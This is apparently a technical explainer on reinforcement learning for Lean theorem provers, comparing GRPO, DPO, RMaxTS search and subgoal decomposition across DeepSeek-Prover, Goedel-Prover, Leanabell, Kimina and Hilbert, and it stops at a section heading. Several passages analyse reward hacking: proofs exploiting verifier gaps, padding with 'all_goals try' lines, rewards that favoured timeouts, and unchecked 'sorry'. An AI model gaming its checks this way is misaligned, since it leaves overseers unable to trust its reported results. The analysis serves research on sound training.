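The formula gives an accepted proof the largest advantage, 5.57, when it is the only success in 32 attempts at a hard theorem. The formula does not account for whether the proof is genuine, so a proof that passed through a gap in the check would get the same advantage, and the 31 legitimate failed attempts would become slightly less likely. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

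GRPO reinforces an exploit less strongly as it becomes more common in the group. When half the proofs use it, each copy has an advantage of 1, and when all 32 use it, the group provides no training signal. But by then the model writes the exploit every time, and no proof in the group has a higher reward that could train the model to stop. In Goedel-Prover's expert iteration, a false proof has as much weight as a genuine one. Under GRPO it can have more, because exploits get the largest advantages on theorems that the model can't otherwise prove. *DeepSeekMath* warns more generally that such algorithms rely fully on the reward, even though no reward is always reliable on complex tasks.

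The usual way of choosing theorems adds to the problem. Groups of samples that are all right or all wrong waste computation, so developers select problems that the model sometimes solves, or discard uniform groups during training and sample more. Bay and Yearick used a Llama model's success rates on 215,608 ordinary mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups would be uniform with 8 samples per problem, and 23% with 32.

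This filter also removes many faulty problems. *LongZero* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about long documents, kept only questions the model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. It reported that the questions the model always failed were often defective. In Lean, a false statement has no genuine proof, so the filter should drop it. But if the model occasionally passes the check by using an exploit, the filter keeps the statement because its results look like those of a hard but provable theorem.

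### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5

Xin and colleagues began with a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that they had fine-tuned on 9.6 million sequences, mostly from expert iteration. For reinforcement learning, they selected about 4,500 theorems from the same data that this model proved at a moderate rate. They gave the model each theorem with two prompts, one asking for the proof alone and one asking for comments in the proof that explained the reasoning in ordinary language. The model wrote 32 proofs per prompt, each at most 2,048 tokens long, and the reward for each proof depended only on whether Lean accepted it.

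The table compares the model before and after this stage, with the reasoning prompt. The ProofNet figures cover both halves of that benchmark.

| Attempts per problem | miniF2F test, before | miniF2F test, after | ProofNet, before | ProofNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48.2% | 50.0% | – | – |
| 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 58.4% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
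| 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% | – | – |

Fine-tuning improved the model much more than reinforcement learning did. With three example proofs in the prompt and 128 attempts per problem, the base model solved 29.7% of the miniF2F test problems. Fine-tuning added about 21 percentage points, and reinforcement learning added another 1.2.

Xin and colleagues were interested that the gain from reinforcement learning didn't disappear with more attempts. The DeepSeekMath team had found that reinforcement learning made their model's most frequent answer correct more often, but didn't raise the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts. They concluded that training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Xin and colleagues argued that theorem proving was different, and that their training had improved the model's fundamental capabilities. Their miniF2F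 results support this, although the 2.8-point gain at 102,400 attempts is seven problems out of 244. Their ProofNet results don't, because at 25,600 attempts the model trained with reinforcement learning did no better than the fine-tuned one.

### A search that rewards new proof states

The same paper introduced RMaxTS, a tree search for use after training that doesn't change the model's weights. It builds on the model's ability to resume a failed proof from its first error. RMaxTS can resume from any proof state it has reached so far, and it uses a rule to choose which one.

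The search stores the states in a tree. If two different tactics lead to the same state, they share a node. Each round has three steps:

1. Starting at the root, choose at every node whether to move to one of its children or to resume the proof there.
2. Have the model write the rest of the proof from the chosen state, run it in Lean, and add the states reached before the first error to the tree.
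3. Record a reward of 1 for every choice on the path if the round added at least one new state, and 0 if it added none.

A reward for finished proofs couldn't guide this search, because the search ends when it finds one. The bonus for new states gives it something to pursue in the meantime. In the first step, the search takes the option with the highest value of

W/N + √(2 ln(N_total)/N)

where N counts how often the search has taken that option, W counts how many of those rounds found a new state, and N_total counts the visits to all options at that node. The first term favours options that have led to new states and the second favours rarely tried ones. New states get harder to find as the tree grows, so old successes become misleading. RMaxTS therefore multiplies the weight of earlier visits by 0.99 each time the search takes the option again.

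With 102,400 samples per problem, RMaxTS solved 62.7% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 60.2% for independent attempts. Xin and colleagues then removed one part at a time. The search solved 61.1% without the bonus, 60.7% when old visits kept their full weight, and 61.1% when the model didn't see the current proof state. Each part seems to help, but even the full search solved only six more problems than independent attempts. With both prompts and twice as many samples, the search solved 63.5%.

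A tactic earns the bonus for reaching a new state even if it rewrites the goal in a useless way that brings the proof no closer. Xin and colleagues left it to future work to train a critic that could judge incomplete proofs.

### Preference pairs and GRPO on Goedel-Prover

Lin and colleagues tried two kinds of further training on their finished Goedel-Prover. The first was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt and makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. They chose about 30,000 theorems that the model had proved in 1 to 4 of 16 attempts, and paired a random accepted proof of each with a random failed one. In a second version of DPO, they used the shortest accepted proof instead of a random one.

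For GRPO they used theorems that the model had proved in at most half of its attempts, and sampled 16 new proofs of each. An accepted proof earned a reward of +8 and a failed one −8. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the calculation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

| Training | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | Average proof length | Average uses of `try` |
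|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.5% | 62.7% | 298 | 1.50 |
| DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 486 | 10.89 |
| DPO with shortest proofs | 59.8% | 63.1% | 308 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 355 | 5.16 |

At 32 attempts, all three methods gained between two and three points. At 3,200 attempts, GRPO's lead over the fine-tuned model shrank to 0.4 points. Lin and colleagues suspected that the training had made the model's proofs less varied, so that extra attempts more often repeated earlier ones.

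They also noticed that the trained models leaned on shortcuts. The Lean command `try` runs a tactic and carries on if it fails, and `all_goals` applies a tactic to every open goal. After DPO, proofs often ended with a long run of lines like these:

```lean
all_goals try norm_num
all_goals try linarith
all_goals try omega
all_goals try decide
```

A proof is valid as long as some line closes the last goal. A pass/fail reward encourages extra `try` lines because they seldom break a proof, sometimes complete one, and add length that the reward doesn't penalize. Lin and colleagues objected that this habit makes proofs slow to check and, in their view, harms the model's reasoning. Training on the shortest proofs removed the habit almost completely, but the gain at 3,200 attempts was still only 0.4 points, so the habit can't be the whole reason extra attempts help so little.

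Their experiments with timeouts, where Lean runs out of time before it finishes checking a proof, show how GRPO treats a group with no accepted proof. When a timeout earned 0 and an error −8, 4.5% of the proofs in testing timed out and the model solved 58.7% of the problems. When both earned −8, timeouts fell to 1.7% and the model solved 60.2%. The formula accounts for the difference. If a timeout earns 0, then in a group with fifteen errors and one timeout, the timeout has the highest reward and gets an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87, the same as a lone correct proof would get among fifteen errors. A reward meant as a milder penalty therefore trained the model to write proofs that time out. Making a timeout worse than an error, at −16, cut timeouts to 0.8% but lowered the share of problems solved to 59.2%, compared with 60.2% under equal penalties.

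The choice of theorems had a less clear effect. Training on theorems that the model had proved in up to a quarter, a half or three quarters of its attempts gave 58.2%, 60.4% and 59.8% respectively, and including theorems it always proved gave 59.2%. These sets also differed in size, from 30,000 to 200,000 theorems, and the differences in score are small compared with the 0.7-point margin that Lin and colleagues report for their main result. Changing the strength of the KL penalty, even to zero, made no significant difference.

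During GRPO training, the average reward kept rising while the share of problems solved within 16 attempts levelled off after about 20 updates. The average reward can rise without the model solving any more problems. If the model goes from 8 accepted proofs in 16 attempts at a theorem to 12, its average reward on that theorem rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the theorem already counted as solved.

### Leanabell-Prover

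In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Kuaishou (2025) further trained two existing 7B provers, Goedel-Prover and the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They first fine-tuned both on about 220,000 theorems with proofs and comments. They then tried to teach the models to catch their own mistakes by showing Claude a failed proof beside a correct one and having it write a commentary in the voice of someone discovering the error on their own.

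The final training stage used GRPO with 32 proofs per theorem, ε = 0.2 and no KL penalty. A proof that passed verification earned the reward even if it produced compiler warnings. That is harmless when the warning is about a redundant step, but `sorry` also produces only a warning, so a pipeline that ignores warnings has to check for `sorry` separately.

Training used only theorems with 2 to 16 accepted proofs out of 32 attempts. This excludes theorems with only one accepted proof, including some that only a rare exploit can prove. A theorem would still be included if an exploit worked twice in 32 attempts, and if no other attempt succeeded, each of those two proofs would have an advantage of 3.87.

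| Starting model and stage | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, fine-tuned | 48.2% | 50.4% |
| after further fine-tuning | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| after GRPO | 56.6% | 59.0% |
| Goedel-Prover | 57.6% | – |
| after further fine-tuning | 58.2% | 59.4% |
| after GRPO | 59.8% | 61.1% |

GRPO added about two points in each case. For the DeepSeek model, the extra fine-tuning added far more than GRPO did. Zhang and colleagues take the results at 128 attempts as a sign that their models can still explore, and the gains didn't shrink between 32 and 128 attempts. But Goedel-Prover's gain faded somewhere between 32 and 3,200 attempts, and these tests cover only the low end of that range.

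Zhang and colleagues had taught their models to correct themselves, but this behavior weakened during GRPO. They attribute this to the base model, which is weak compared with those used for reasoning in natural language. The reward may also have contributed, because an accepted proof earns 1 whether or not self-criticism precedes it. They also tried Dr. GRPO, and training went much the same way. Their explanation is that accepted and rejected Lean proofs have similar lengths, so its length correction has little effect.

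### When training narrows the range of proofs

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied the loss of variety directly. They started from the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and used settings close to those of Xin and colleagues, with 32 samples per theorem and a KL coefficient of 0.02. Most of their theorems came from the part of Lean Workbook that an earlier prover had solved. They trained on 9,600 and held back 200 for testing. GRPO clearly raised the success rate for 1 to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the trained model solved fewer of the held-out theorems than the starting model.

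The same training improvement can affect results differently at small and large attempt budgets. Suppose training multiplies the model's chance of proving a theorem by 1.2. If the chance was one half, a single attempt now succeeds 60% of the time instead of 50%, but at least one of 512 attempts was already almost certain to succeed. If the chance was 1 in 512, a single attempt still almost always fails, while the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. Better results at large budgets therefore depend on raising the probability of proofs that the model rarely writes.

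GRPO rarely raised the probability of unlikely correct proofs. For the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked each group's proofs by their probability under the starting model, then checked which accepted proofs had become more likely after training. The most probable ones usually had, but the least probable almost never had. This "rank bias", as they call it, also appeared in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a small network. Nothing in GRPO's formula favours probable proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes.

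A large advantage gives a lone accepted proof more weight in the update, but doesn't guarantee that the proof becomes more likely. Being the only accepted proof in a group is also different from being an improbable one. If the accepted proof was among the more probable texts in its group, rank bias wouldn't hold it back.

As a remedy, He and colleagues lowered the reward for accepted proofs that the model was already likely to generate. In a group of 32, the most probable proof earns about 0.76 if Lean accepts it, the least probable earns 1, and the others fall in between. Failed proofs still earn 0. If Lean accepts only those two, their advantages become 3.3 and 4.4, instead of 3.87 for both. If Lean accepts only one proof, its advantage stays the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change in the size of a single reward.

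They also tested two or three passes over each batch instead of one. After the first pass, clipping stops probable proofs from becoming more likely, so the later passes reinforce the rarer ones. The extra passes slow training, since each took about 70 seconds, compared with about 120 seconds to generate and check the batch.

Both changes improved results when the model had many attempts at each theorem, but the new reward slightly lowered them at one or two attempts. Over a single run through the 9,600 training theorems, the starting model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860, GRPO with two passes 8,008, and GRPO with two passes and the new reward 8,065. The improved versions also used a stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.10. In a separate test, the stronger penalty alone prevented the decline at many attempts but brought little improvement over the starting model. He and colleagues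 mention another remedy from earlier work, averaging the trained model's weights with those of an early version, which later provers adopted.

In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the new recipe roughly matched DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained model. At 128 attempts, it solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's model, and 50.6% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 51.2%. DeepSeek's model had gained more than four points over the fine-tuned version on the held-out theorems, so ordinary GRPO can still improve results at 128 attempts. The two projects trained on different theorems, and He and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of DeepSeek's because training was unstable.

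The new reward relies on the check being sound, and He et al. call Lean a "perfect verifier". If a gap in the check lets through a false proof of a kind the model rarely writes, the reward gives that proof a larger share of the credit than the more likely genuine proofs alongside it.

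## How does splitting a theorem into subgoals help train a prover?

A theorem that the model never proves adds nothing to expert iteration, and a group of 32 failed proofs has no effect under GRPO. One solution is to split the theorem into easier intermediate statements, called subgoals, and have the model prove those. Ren and colleagues built the training of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 around this idea.

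Suppose a proof has three parts and the model gets each part right one time in ten. It then writes the whole proof correctly one time in 1,000, so 96 attempts at the whole proof have about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model instead splits the 96 attempts evenly, with 32 for each part, it has about a 90% chance of proving all three, and each attempt is shorter. This calculation assumes that someone has already found the right three parts.

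### From a plan to a joined proof

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's pipeline prompts DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, to analyse the problem in ordinary language, split the proof into steps, and translate each step into a Lean statement. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't have to prove the steps, because general-purpose models were then poor at writing complete Lean proofs. Its output is a proof sketch in Lean, made up of `have` statements that each end in `sorry`.

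One miniF2F problem asks for a proof that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, used it to illustrate an earlier version of the method. A sketch in DeepSeek's format could look like this:

```lean
theorem ineq (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (5 * a - 1) ^ 2 + 3 * a ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 = (5 * a - 1) ^ 2 + 3 * a ^ 2 := by sorry
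  have h₃ : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 := by sorry
  linarith
```

The first subgoal is that a certain sum of squares is never negative, the second is that this sum equals 28a² − 10a + 1, and the third follows from the other two. The tactic `linarith` then derives the theorem from `h₃`. If Lean reports no errors, only warnings about `sorry`, the subgoals are well-formed and together imply the theorem, though they may still be false.

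The pipeline then turns each subgoal into a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as hypotheses. The third becomes:

```lean
theorem sub₃ (a : ℝ)
    (h₁ : 0 ≤ (5 * a - 1) ^ 2 + 3 * a ^ 2)
    (h₂ : 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 = (5 * a - 1) ^ 2 + 3 * a ^ 2) :
    0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 := by
  rw [h₂]
  exact h₁
```

A 7B prover searches for proofs of these small theorems, which costs far less than searching with a large model. Here the proof rewrites the goal with `h₂` and then cites `h₁`. The other two subgoals need one tactic each. When the prover has solved all three, the pipeline puts the proofs where the `sorry` placeholders were:

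```lean
theorem ineq (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (5 * a - 1) ^ 2 + 3 * a ^ 2 := by positivity
  have h₂ : 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 = (5 * a - 1) ^ 2 + 3 * a ^ 2 := by ring
  have h₃ : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 := by
    rw [h₂]
    exact h₁
  linarith
```

If DeepSeek-V3 proposes a false subgoal, the search for its proof fails, so the pipeline can't combine the subgoal proofs into a full proof. A mistake in the plan wastes computation but doesn't let a false theorem pass.

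A sketch can also be correct without making the problem easier. Ren and colleagues show the trained model's plan for a 1992 Olympiad problem about integers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The goal is to show that (p, q, r) is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The sketch has four subgoals: p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4, and the conclusion of the theorem itself, which leaves almost all of the proof to the fourth. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) includes a GPT-5 sketch of the proof that there are infinitely many primes. Its first two subgoals are identical and trivial, and its fifth restates the theorem. Sketches like these still pass a check that the subgoals imply the theorem, because every theorem implies itself.

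### Subgoals as training problems

Ren and colleagues also used the subgoals as new training problems, in two versions. One version keeps the earlier subgoals as hypotheses, as in `sub₃`. The other leaves them out:

```lean
theorem sub₃' (a : ℝ) : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 1 := by
  sorry
```

With the hypotheses, the proof takes two short steps. Without them, the problem is about as hard as the original theorem, because the prover has to find the sum of squares itself. The search for joined proofs uses only the version with hypotheses, but both versions go into the training set. One hard problem therefore produces several of different difficulty, including the intermediate ones that Polu and colleagues had found missing from their collection. Ren and colleagues call this a curriculum.

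The team added the subgoal problems to ordinary expert iteration, along with newly translated problems and several public collections. The subgoal problems were meant to help with the harder problems in the validation half of miniF2F. In each round, the model attempted only the problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved. To speed up the rounds, it wrote its proofs without reasoning first.

The version with hypotheses can produce vacuous theorems. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 proposes the false subgoal a² < 0. Every later subgoal then has a² < 0 as a hypothesis, so the prover can prove these subgoals by deriving a contradiction. The false subgoal can't be proved, so there will be no joined proof, but the proofs of the later subgoals could still enter the training data. The `False` filter from DeepSeek-Prover V1 would catch many of these cases. Ren and colleagues say their training largely follows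 the earlier versions, but they don't mention applying this filter to subgoals.

### A few hundred joined proofs

Expert iteration produced a model that writes proofs directly. To teach a model to plan first, Ren and colleagues needed examples of a plan followed by a proof that carries it out. They used problems that the 7B prover had failed to prove whole but whose subgoals it had all proved. For each problem, they joined the subgoal proofs into a complete proof and appended it to DeepSeek-V3's chain of thought, the ordinary-language reasoning that had led to the sketch.

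This yielded only a few hundred examples, but neither model could easily have produced them alone. DeepSeek-V3 could plan the proofs but struggled to complete them in Lean, and the 7B prover had proved these theorems only once they were split into subgoals. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the 671B base model on these examples and the direct proofs from expert iteration. The model learned Lean from the direct proofs, and the longer examples served as the cold start for reasoning.

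### Rewarding proofs that keep to the plan

Ren and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO. In each step, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. Each output could have up to 32,768 tokens, 16 times the limit for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The reward was again pass/fail. The training used only problems that were hard for the fine-tuned model but that it could sometimes solve.

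During training, the model's proofs often departed from its own plans, which a pass/fail reward does not prevent. Ren and colleagues therefore added a consistency reward in the early training steps that penalised proofs missing any of the planned `have` statements.

Under GRPO, even a small penalty of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose Lean accepts all 32 proofs in a group, but half of them leave out a planned lemma. With the pass/fail reward alone, the group has no effect on the model. If leaving out a lemma lowers the reward by any amount, the 16 proofs that keep to the plan get an advantage of 1 and the other 16 get −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The penalty also discourages proofs that find a better route than the plan, which may be a reason to use it only early in training.

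Ren and colleagues report that the consistency reward improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but they give no figures. They also don't say how large the penalty was or when they stopped using it.

The consistency reward compares the proof's structure with the plan and doesn't test whether the plan's mathematics is right. In one case, the printed plan for the 1992 problem derives 3qr − 6q − 6r + 7 = 0 and wrongly concludes that (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47. The correct value is 20, but the error is harmless because the left side is at least 72, so the case is impossible either way. Lean checks only the formal proof, so a model can earn the full reward with a faulty argument in its plan.

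### Distillation and the miniF2F results

Ren and colleagues also trained a 7B model by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). They started from the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 base model and raised the amount of text it can handle from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on outputs the 671B model produced during reinforcement learning, along with direct proofs from expert iteration. Finally, they trained it with the same reinforcement learning as the large model.

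The table shows results on the miniF2F test split when the DeepSeek models reason before writing the proof, with the 72B Kimina-Prover Preview for comparison.

| Attempts per problem | Kimina-Prover Preview, 72B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 68.9% | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 80.7% | 82.0% | 88.9% |

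The 7B model beat a model ten times its size at every budget. The gap between Ren and colleagues' two models grows from 3.3 points at one attempt to 6.8 at 32, then hardly changes up to 8,192, although they write that it widens considerably with more attempts. Of the 27 test problems that the large model never solved, 10 come from the International Mathematical Olympiad. On the undergraduate problems in ProofNet's test half, the large model solved 37.1% with 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.9% for STP with 25,600. Some of the PutnamBench proofs first credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were false, so its results there need more care.

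During the curriculum, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the sketches and a 7B prover filled them in. Ren and colleagues also report that the two models solved 220 of the 244 validation problems this way, or 90.2%. The finished 671B model then made 8,192 attempts at each of the other 24 and solved two more. The researchers take this as evidence that a general-purpose model can support complex formal proofs with a small prover's help. The 90.2% figure isn't comparable with the test results because the curriculum targeted these problems, the prover trained on their subgoals, and the solutions accumulated over the whole run. Ren and colleagues don't say how many attempts the 220 solutions took.

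The test results show that the full recipe works, but not how much the subgoals contributed. With 32 attempts, the new 7B model solved far more problems than Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which have the same base, but it also had more training problems, longer outputs and a 671B teacher. To isolate the contribution of the subgoals, one would need runs such as these, which the paper doesn't report:

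- expert iteration on the same problems without the subgoal theorems, or with only one of the two versions
- reinforcement learning without the cold start, or with a cold start that doesn't come from joined proofs
- the fine-tuned 671B model before reinforcement learning
- reinforcement learning without the consistency reward

The paper compares only its two model sizes and two prompting modes, with and without reasoning. The prompting comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subgoals either, because the curriculum contributed to the training data for both modes.

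### Rewarding a lemma when the theorem fails

An earlier project did include a control. In *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) trained a 7B model to propose its own lemmas in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The model writes a proof that may state new lemmas, then proves each lemma separately, if necessary with further lemmas, so the full proof forms a tree. Dong and colleagues call a proof "locally correct" if it works assuming its lemmas hold, and "globally correct" if the lemmas also have correct proofs.

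In DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning, the model earns the main reward only for proving the whole theorem. Dong and colleagues also rewarded their model for each lemma it proved, even if the theorem remained unproved. One proposed lemma stated that the shortest path between two points of a network is no longer than any other path between them. The model proved this lemma, which became training data even though the model made mistakes in the proof of the theorem that was supposed to use it. Of the lemmas it proved during training, 37.7% were not in the original dataset.

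The training theorems came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large Isabelle library. Dong and colleagues removed the human-written lemmas that led up to each theorem, so the model had to find its own. The table gives the share of theorems proved within 16 attempts. The second set contains only theorems from files submitted after the base model's training data cutoff.

| Training | Held-out theorems | Newer theorems |
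|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without lemma proposals | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| followed by reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuning with lemma proposals | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| followed by reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 39.5% |

Learning to propose lemmas made the model worse at first. Dong and colleagues suspect that proposing correct lemmas is hard enough to distract the model from learning direct proofs. Reinforcement learning then raised the lemma-proposing model's score on the held-out theorems by 4.7 points, but slightly hurt the model that didn't propose lemmas. The final model beat the best model without lemmas by 2.1 points on the held-out theorems, but by only 0.1 points on the newer ones.

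Most of the gain came from theorems whose human proofs have at most two levels of lemmas. The proposed lemmas were usually simple, and some reworded lemmas already in the library. This suggests that a 7B model can learn to split easy theorems by trial and error, but that splitting helps it little on hard ones, where it should matter most. DeepSeek's pipeline avoids this difficulty by taking its plans from a much larger model.

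*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* reports a more favourable result, also with 7B models. In its experiments, reinforcement learning trained models to split proofs into lemmas, which helped them keep improving when training would otherwise have levelled off. The lemma-based models also needed fewer samples than models that write whole proofs.

### Splitting theorems without training for it

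Developers can also split theorems only at proving time, with models not specially trained for it, which is how the method began. Jiang and colleagues' *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* starts from a proof in ordinary language, written by a person or a language model. OpenAI's Codex turns this proof into an Isabelle sketch, and conventional proof-search software fills the gaps. On its own, the software solved 20.9% of the problems in the test half of miniF2F. It solved 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs and 38.9% with sketches based on proofs written by a language model.

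Jiang and colleagues then removed one part at a time from the version with human proofs. The system solved 34.0% of the problems without the informal proof, and 30.3% when Codex had to write the details as well as the sketch. Both parts therefore helped, but leaving the details to specialised software helped more.

By 2025, general-purpose models had become much better planners. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Delta Prover, which uses an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Pro and no trained prover. Gemini first tries to prove the theorem directly, revising its proof in response to Lean's error messages. If this fails, it writes a sketch that splits the theorem into subgoals and tries to prove each one in the same way. If some subgoals remain unproved, Gemini receives a list of them and writes a new sketch.

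Delta Prover solved 95.9% of the miniF2F test problems with at most 16,384 model calls per problem, while independent attempts by the same model with the same limit solved 49.1%. This difference includes the effects of both revising proofs and splitting theorems. Zhou and colleagues tested splitting separately on only one problem, from the 2019 Olympiad. Revision alone failed after 1,024 calls, but the full system split the problem into 83 subgoals and solved them in 332 calls, about four each. One problem isn't enough to tell how often splitting lets the system prove a theorem that revision alone can't.

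*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines a general-purpose model with a trained prover, either DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B or Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. The prover first makes four attempts at the theorem. If they fail, the general-purpose model writes a sketch, and the prover makes four attempts at each subgoal. For any subgoal still open, the general-purpose model assesses whether the statement is true and correctly formulated. If it finds a problem, it revises the sketch. Otherwise it tries to write a short proof itself, and if that fails, the system splits the subgoal again, up to five levels deep. DeepSeek's paper also calls its search recursive, but the steps it describes split each theorem only once.

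The 7B DeepSeek prover helped solve 98.4% of the miniF2F test problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner. The same prover, working alone and without reasoning first, solved 61.3% with four attempts and 75.0% with 8,192. So for many problems, the prover's main difficulty was finding the steps. But problems that needed splitting took an average of 420 calls to Gemini and 205 to the prover, and the hardest used 27 million tokens.

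Repeated splitting also helped. With the Goedel prover, the share of problems solved rose from 75% without splitting to 98.4% with two levels. Gemini could also write short proofs of subgoals, which might account for part of that rise. But when Varambally and colleagues stopped Gemini from doing this, the system still reached comparable results with more levels of splitting.

The planner's quality mattered more than the prover's. The table shows Hilbert's miniF2F results for the planner and prover pairs that Varambally and colleagues tested.

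| Planner | With DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | With Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 90.8% |

With the smaller Gemini model, the weaker prover did better than the stronger one. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Hilbert solved fewer problems than the 92.2% that the Goedel prover had solved alone with 8,192 attempts. The gap between planners was far larger on PutnamBench, where Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 88 with gpt-oss-120b. Splitting theorems with the weaker planner barely helped on these harder problems, since the Goedel prover alone, correcting its own errors, had solved 86 of 644.

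Varambally and colleagues plan to train new provers and planners on the proofs that Hilbert finds. DeepSeek's cold start used a similar approach on a small scale, training on a few hundred proofs that two models produced together.

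## How are provers trained to reason at length before writing the proof?

DeepSeek's subgoal pipeline needed one model to plan a proof and another to fill in the steps. The Numina and Kimi teams trained a single model, Kimina-Prover Preview (April 2025), to do both in one piece of text. It works through a problem in ordinary language, tries out fragments of Lean, reconsiders them, and then writes the complete proof. In its slides on the model, Project Numina describes this as flattening a proof search into one chain of thought.

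Lean checks only the finished proof, so the model gets no messages from Lean while it writes, unlike in a tree search. This is true in both training and testing. The fragments in the model's reasoning are therefore guesses about what Lean will accept. The team used a context window of 32,000 tokens to leave room for the reasoning. They used no tree search and no second model to score partial proofs.

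### A format that mixes argument and Lean

Each output has a thinking part, enclosed in special tags, followed by the complete Lean proof. In the thinking part, ordinary sentences alternate with short blocks of tactics. For example, one miniF2F problem gives an arithmetic sequence whose seventh term is 30 and whose eleventh is 60, and the task is to prove that the twenty-first is 135.

Write a for the first term and d for the step. Reasoning in this format could begin by noting that four steps add 30, so d is 15/2, and try the line

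```lean
have hd : d = 15 / 2 := by linarith
```

It could then work out that a = 30 − 6 · 15/2 = −15, and try

```lean
have ha : a = -15 := by linarith
```

The final part puts the pieces together:

```lean
theorem seq (a d : ℝ) (h₀ : a + 6 * d = 30) (h₁ : a + 10 * d = 60) :
    a + 20 * d = 135 := by
  have hd : d = 15 / 2 := by linarith
  have ha : a = -15 := by linarith
  rw [ha, hd]
  norm_num
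```

The team wanted the reasoning to lead to the proof, so they required its tactic blocks to cover at least 60% of the final code. Counted by lines, the two fragments above cover half of the four-line proof, so the reasoning would need to include one more line to qualify. The single tactic `linarith` also proves this theorem, but an output that derived d and a in its reasoning and then used only `linarith` as the proof would break the rule.

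The rule doesn't test whether the reasoning produced the proof, so a model can satisfy it by writing the whole proof in the thinking part and copying it. The rule also doesn't cover the ordinary sentences between the fragments, so a wrong argument can appear alongside correct code, as it did in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's plan for the 1992 Olympiad problem.

### Two ways to make a cold start

The Kimina team taught Qwen2.5-72B this format by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Ren and colleagues, the team started with complete formal proofs and their ordinary-language versions, then had a general-purpose model write the thinking that leads to them. In DeepSeek's cold start, by contrast, the planner reasons about an unproved theorem before the formal proof is written.

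Working backwards from finished proofs makes it easier to collect many examples, since each proof can supply one, whereas DeepSeek had only a few hundred. But this method can't cover a theorem that has no formal proof yet, and DeepSeek's examples were all theorems that its 7B prover had failed to prove end to end.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote its plans without a proof to work from, so they contain only ideas that it could find from the problem itself. An explanation written from a finished proof may not show how to find the ideas it uses. For example, 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 holds because (5a − 1)² + 3a² is never negative. Someone explaining the finished proof can introduce this sum of squares in the first sentence, but a model given only the theorem has to find it.

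Neither team trained the same base model with both kinds of cold start. DeepSeek's 7B model outperformed the 72B Kimina-Prover Preview, but it also learned from a 671B model's outputs, so the result is weak evidence of which cold start is better. The Kimina team also mixed data on ordinary mathematical reasoning into reinforcement learning, which they hoped would make the model better at reflecting on its own steps.

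### The reinforcement learning step

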